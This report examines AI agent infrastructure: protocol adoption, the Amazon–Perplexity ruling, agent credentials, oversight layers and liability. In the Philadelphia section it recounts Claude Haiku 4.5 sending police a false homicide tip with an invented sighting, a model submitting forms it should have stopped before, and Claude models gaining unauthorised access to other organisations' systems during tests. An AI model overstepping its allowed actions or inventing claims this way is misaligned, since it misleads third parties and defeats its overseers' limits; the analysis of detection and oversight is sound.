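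A large firm's support is not enough by itself. OpenAI closed its ChatGPT plugins in 2024, about a year after launching them, and A2A does not yet have a record of use comparable to MCP's, despite Google's backing. The benefit to early adopters best explains how MCP started, while large firms' support better explains how it reached ordinary services. Highway agencies had neither advantage, because they could not build a small, cheap piece of an automated lane that was useful on its own, and no carmaker had millions of customers waiting to use one.

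### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A screen-using agent needs no new equipment from a website's owner, but the owner may not want it there. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop through a user's Amazon account. In March 2026, a federal court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August.

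The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the shopper's machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The federal computer-crime law penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

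Amazon argued that an agent does much more than passively display pages, as a browser does, and that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. It also objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. Amazon also has a commercial interest, because agents can ignore the advertising it sells to reach human shoppers.

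Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Digital-rights groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity. They argued that people who may shop on a site themselves should be free to choose software to help them. The judges were sympathetic, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

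A site owner may still object to shopping agents that have their users' permission. Each agent does little that its user could not do, but millions of them could put more load on the site than the owner planned for. Stein warns that agents could flood government websites designed for people, though he describes such large-scale harms as mostly theoretical so far.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court because the judges had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its computer-crime claims. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The ruling's reasoning may not protect an agent whose browser runs in the developer's data centre, because the developer's computers would then contact the shop directly.

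Access is a weak point in the comparison between screen-using agents and self-contained cars. Waymo's cars drive on public roads that are open to any vehicle that meets the legal requirements. A website is private, and its owner can forbid agents, try to detect and block them, or redesign its pages to make their work harder. A screen-using agent does not need the owner to build anything, but it does need permission from the owner or a court.

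### Agents with access to users' accounts

Access became a more pressing issue in 2026 as ChatGPT and Claude gained more ways to act through their users' accounts. In September the Agentic AI Foundation reported that OpenAI was bringing full MCP support to ChatGPT, including tools that take actions. If a user asks for help preparing for a meeting, ChatGPT may check the user's calendar, find related messages and emails, and read documents from Google Drive. By November, according to Faisal, Claude users could choose from more than 10,000 MCP connectors, which link Claude to outside services, and new features let Claude work longer without supervision. The number of connectors does not measure how many people let an agent buy or book things for them.

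Even so, these agents change the decision a business faces. In the 1990s, General Magic asked airlines to prepare for agents that hardly any of their customers had. A railway considering an MCP server in late 2026 can expect some of its passengers to have agents already, and those agents may try to use its website whether or not it builds the server.

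## Identity, attribution and incident systems for AI agents

A railway that sells tickets to passengers' agents will want to know who is responsible for each agent, what it may buy and whom to contact if it does something wrong. The tool and payment protocols leave much of this unspecified. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed filling the gap with agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that influence how it deals with others and affects them. The definition excludes training a model to follow instructions, and the memory and computing power an agent needs to run. They compare agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer by changing the conditions in which people drive rather than by training drivers.

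### Attributing actions, shaping interactions and repairing harm

Chan and colleagues describe nine kinds of infrastructure, which serve three functions:

| Function | Infrastructure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing actions | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company |
| | Certification | Confirms or withdraws claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
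| | Agent ID | Identifies one running agent and holds its certificates |
| Shaping interactions | Agent channel | Separates agents' traffic to a service from all other traffic |
| | Oversight layer | Lets a user or someone else intervene in what an agent does |
| | Communication protocol | Helps agents work together |
| | Commitment device | Enforces agreements between agents |
| Detecting and repairing harm | Incident reporting | Lets people and other agents report problems |
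| | Rollback | Cancels or reverses an agent's actions |

Some of these systems face the two-sided adoption problem. An agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it, and two agents can communicate only if both use the same protocol. An oversight layer or a rollback system, by contrast, helps the first company that installs it, because it limits the damage when the company's agents malfunction. Commitment devices can wait until agents can negotiate complicated agreements. Chan and colleagues take no position on overall priorities, but suggest that groups with little money might begin with infrastructure that does not need wide adoption.

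### How an agent credential would work

An agent credential is a digital document that ties an agent to someone who answers for it and states what the agent may do. For the train ticket, it could work like this:

1. The traveller signs in to an issuer that has already checked their identity, such as a bank, and approves one purchase: a ticket to York for at most £80, within the next 15 minutes.
2. The issuer writes these limits into a short file and signs it with a secret key. The agent sends the file to the railway with its request.
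3. The railway uses the issuer's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the file. It compares the request with the limits and checks whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential.
4. The railway stores the credential with its record of the sale, so that it can trace a disputed purchase.
5. If the traveller cancels or someone steals the credential, the issuer adds it to a list of withdrawn credentials. Otherwise it expires after 15 minutes.

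The agent may also pass part of the job to another agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives a rule for this, called scope attenuation. An agent may pass on only permissions it holds itself, so no agent in the chain may do anything the traveller did not approve. An agent that may spend £80 could let a second agent spend £50, and the second agent could not raise that limit. To confirm that the rule was followed, the railway would have to inspect the whole chain of handovers, but no standard in use lets it do so when there are several.

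Short-lived credentials limit the harm from theft. Someone who steals a 15-minute credential at a random moment can use it for seven and a half minutes on average, even at a railway that never checks the list of withdrawn credentials. But an agent on a longer job has to keep getting new credentials from the issuer, so if the issuer's computers failed, all the agents that rely on it would stop within 15 minutes.

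Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's licence plate and registry. A railway that deals with a traveller's agent does not have to learn the traveller's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

The certificates that NHTSA planned for car radios could not stop a car from broadcasting the wrong position, and agent credentials have the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so confirming an agent's identity does not guarantee what it will do.

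### Standards and official work in 2026

Parts of this system already exist. Otsuka and colleagues compared the main standards in April 2026:

| Standard | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, widely used for signing in to apps | Limited permission to act for a user | Chains of several agents |
| SPIFFE | Proof of which running program is making a request | Limits on what the program may do |
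| MCP | Access to tools, with support for OAuth | Identity, which its designers left out |
| A2A | Signed descriptions of agents | Rules on consent and on how long permission lasts |
| OpenID Foundation proposals | A way to show that an agent is acting on a user's behalf | Approval by a person, which is too slow for large numbers of agents |
| A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force | One design that combines existing standards | Its security sections, which are unfinished |

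None of these covers a credential from issue to withdrawal. Proving which program is making a request is the best-developed part, while managing permissions across several agents is largely unsolved. Companies also sell products that issue or check agent credentials, but their formats are incompatible.

Many organisations do not use even the existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures showing that only 21.9 percent treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys, which work like passwords. When several agents share a key, the key alone cannot show which of them sent a request.

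Official work in the United States is at an early stage. The cybersecurity centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, has published a concept paper that identifies five areas of work but gives no guidance on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The United States had no federal law on AI identity when Otsuka and colleagues wrote. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026.

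In May 2026 Singapore also hosted an international meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to its report, including Chan and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The report's ten principles for managing agents include traceable identity, records that others can audit, a way to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. It also lists systems for identifying agents as a research priority.

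The participants found that practice varied. Compatible tools exist for some of the principles, but researchers are still working out how to manage groups of interacting agents, or agents assembled from several suppliers' parts. The participants also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Agreement among competitors and governments carries some weight, but it doesn't commit any of them to pay for the systems. The highway consortium's members likewise agreed to study automated lanes without promising to build any.

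### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the test. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but had not ruled out forms altogether. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took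 unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

The police did not learn of the model's role for 81 days. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

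Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but only because a spam filter caught it.

A credential would have helped only if Anthropic had attached one to everything its test agents sent and the police website had checked for it. The site could then have rejected the tip or recorded whom to call about it. Requiring all visitors to identify themselves would have been worse, because it could deter witnesses who are afraid to give their names. Labelling only the agents avoids that problem but depends on their owners to apply the labels.

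An oversight layer would have been simpler: Anthropic could have programmed the software around the model to hold every form until a person approved it, without changing the police website. Such a block is also more reliable than an instruction. Fortune reports that in a separate case, an Anthropic model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

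Faster discovery would have mattered much more than faster reporting for detecting and repairing the harm. Of the 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents within three days of discovery would have brought the news only six days sooner, while a daily check of the logs for submitted forms could have brought it more than two months sooner. The police could then have deleted the tip, which is about all a rollback could have achieved. If detectives had acted on the tip, deleting it would not have restored their time or undone a visit to the victim's family.

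Anthropic had already had trouble finding more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the model had internet access. The company discovered the omission while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and then found the fourth incident, which was seven months old.

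Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had found no other cases as severe. It discovered the police tip 19 days later. A false tip is less serious than a break-in, so the earlier report may have been correct, but a search for severe incidents can miss smaller harms.

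Public records could not have filled the gap. The AI Incident Database collects press reports and groups similar incidents under the first one reported, which helps people see patterns. But the press had nothing to report about the tip until Anthropic told the police.

### Deployment without the infrastructure

Automated cars could not greatly increase throughput without a dedicated lane, so deployment stalled because nobody built the lanes. Agents can write software or book travel without an identity system, and companies are already deploying them on shared keys. The highway record therefore gives little reason to expect agent deployment to wait for identity systems. The greater risk is that agents will spread before anyone builds the systems that would make them accountable.

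Automatic train braking is a closer precedent than the automated lane. Trains already ran without it, and the railroads had to pay for equipment whose safety benefits went largely to passengers and people near the tracks. They installed it across the required network only after Congress made them.

In the case of the police tip, Anthropic would likewise have paid to block the form, while the police and the victim's family would have gained most of the protection. A company has a stronger reason to prevent harm to its own customers, since a rollback that restores a deleted file makes its agent easier to sell. Even customers are not always protected, since most of the MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues examined did not make the agent wait for approval.

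Some uses of agents may have to wait for an identity system, however. Participants in the Singapore meeting reported that doubts about reliability and security were holding back adoption. For example, a bank might refuse large payments from agents until it can check their credentials. Companies that build the identity system could then charge for it, because it would make new business possible.

Credentials would spread by arithmetic similar to that of car radios. If agents and websites meet at random, the share of encounters in which a website can identify the agent is the share of agents that carry credentials multiplied by the share of websites that check them. If 80 percent of agents carry credentials and 10 percent of websites check them, websites can identify the agent in only 8 percent of encounters.

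The two shares would grow at different speeds. A few large developers could raise *a* quickly through software updates, whereas radios could spread only as drivers replaced their cars. Websites would probably be slower to add checks because there are so many of them, and a small police site has little reason to pay for checks until something goes wrong. Security companies that check visitors for many websites could speed up adoption.

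### Who would run the system

Someone has to issue the credentials, keep a list of revoked ones and decide which issuers to trust. If developers did this for their own agents, the companies under scrutiny would control the evidence. An independent identity company would avoid that conflict of interest but would have to persuade websites to accept its format.

Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry that would tie each agent to a person or company, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents. Anyone harmed by an agent would then have someone to sue. But whoever runs the registry could exclude a business from much of the online economy, so businesses would need a way to appeal.

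The automated highway program never settled who would run the lanes, partly because a lane needed land and public money. A registry needs much less of both, and several can operate at once if websites accept credentials from more than one. However, websites have to vet each additional issuer.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Blycha and colleagues emphasise that existing protocols can show that someone gave an agent technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Europe's AI Act, for example, sorts systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority.

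Courts are applying existing law to AI systems. In a 2024 case cited by Blycha and colleagues, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California refused to dismiss a claim that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. Under a new European Union directive on defective products, courts take into account whether a product can keep learning after its sale.

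California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The lawsuit follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including one in July that affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Responsibility for the Philadelphia tip is relatively clear. Anthropic made the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test, so, like Waymo, it has few others to blame. But if a traveller uses one company's agent, built on a second company's model, and that agent passes the job to a third company's agent, each company could blame the others for a mistaken purchase, much as carmakers, owners and highway agencies could have done after a crash in a platoon.

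It is unsettled whether companies that deploy agents should face strict liability. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless companies could manage and insure the risk. Liability might also encourage companies to pay for risk management and insurance, but only if victims could identify the responsible company.

Liability can discourage owners from adopting the credentials it depends on. In an example with invented numbers, an agent causes $1,000 of harm to other people each year, and victims can trace 20 percent of it to the agent's owner. Under strict liability, the owner pays $200. If the agent carried a credential that made all the harm traceable, the owner would pay $1,000, so adopting the credential voluntarily would cost $800 a year. The owner would have a reason to adopt one if the law required it, or if websites refused agents without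 credentials and access to those websites was worth more than $800 a year.

### Developers as their own evaluators

The highway consortium both promoted and assessed automated highways, and AI developers are in a similar position. Anthropic made the model, ran the test, searched the logs, judged the impact and chose what to publish. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

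Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's report how many cases its search missed, although the company did disclose an embarrassing incident that the police might never have linked to it. After the July disclosures of unauthorised access, a member of Congress asked Anthropic for its logs. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the company's response "insufficient" because it had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. One question was how often in the past year the company's internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits.

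Outside evaluation helped Anthropic, which found its missing transcripts only because it was preparing material for METR. The highway consortium had no comparable outside review until the Department of Transportation was already changing course.

People who propose agent infrastructure can have an interest in assessing it favourably. Blycha and colleagues argue that responsible deployment in large organisations will require some form of their own design, but they list testing it in practice as an open question.

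### Where the comparison with highways is weakest

Software is much cheaper to change than a road. Within 11 days of finding the tip, Anthropic had published its report and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Developers could also replace a poor credential format through an update, whereas Utah's transportation department had to replace its roadside radios when the technology changed. Websites would have to update their software too, but a mistaken choice would still be easier to correct.

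There are also fewer parties to organise. A handful of companies make the most capable agents, so an agreement among them could cover much of the market without involving millions of private buyers. Open-weight models limit what such an agreement could achieve, because anyone can download and run them and remove any label the developer added. The report from the Singapore meeting estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

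Deliberate misuse makes agents harder to manage than automated cars. People in a platoon would have had good reason to keep their equipment working because their safety depended on it, but some people who run agents want to deceive. Chan and colleagues warn that such people can strip identifying data from what an agent sends, or create many false identities to swamp an online vote.

A website could therefore learn little from a missing credential. The visitor might be a person, an honest agent whose developer has not adopted credentials, or a fraudster's agent. To exclude the fraudster, the website would have to require proof from people as well, perhaps through an intermediary that keeps their names private. Voluntary labels are better suited to accidents such as the Philadelphia tip, where the agent's owner did not want to hide.

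### The case against early standards

Several earlier projects chose or sought a standard before anyone knew what would be useful. Examples are FIPA's rules for agents, the car radios that US regulators later told users to replace, and the single specification planned for automated highways.

A credential standard written in 2026 could repeat these mistakes. It might suit an agent that buys one ticket but not one that directs thousands of other agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for governing agents are changing so quickly that any description of them will soon be out of date. Compulsory registration could also burden small developers more than large ones, and a certificate could lead websites to trust an agent that later behaves badly.

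Waiting also makes any later switch more expensive, even to a better standard, because companies are already building on shared keys and incompatible credentials.

The argument for waiting is strongest where many parties must agree on details that are still changing, such as how to pass permission through a chain of agents. It is weak for precautions that a developer can take alone. Anthropic did not need a common standard to block form submissions during its tests, search its logs each day or tell the police promptly.
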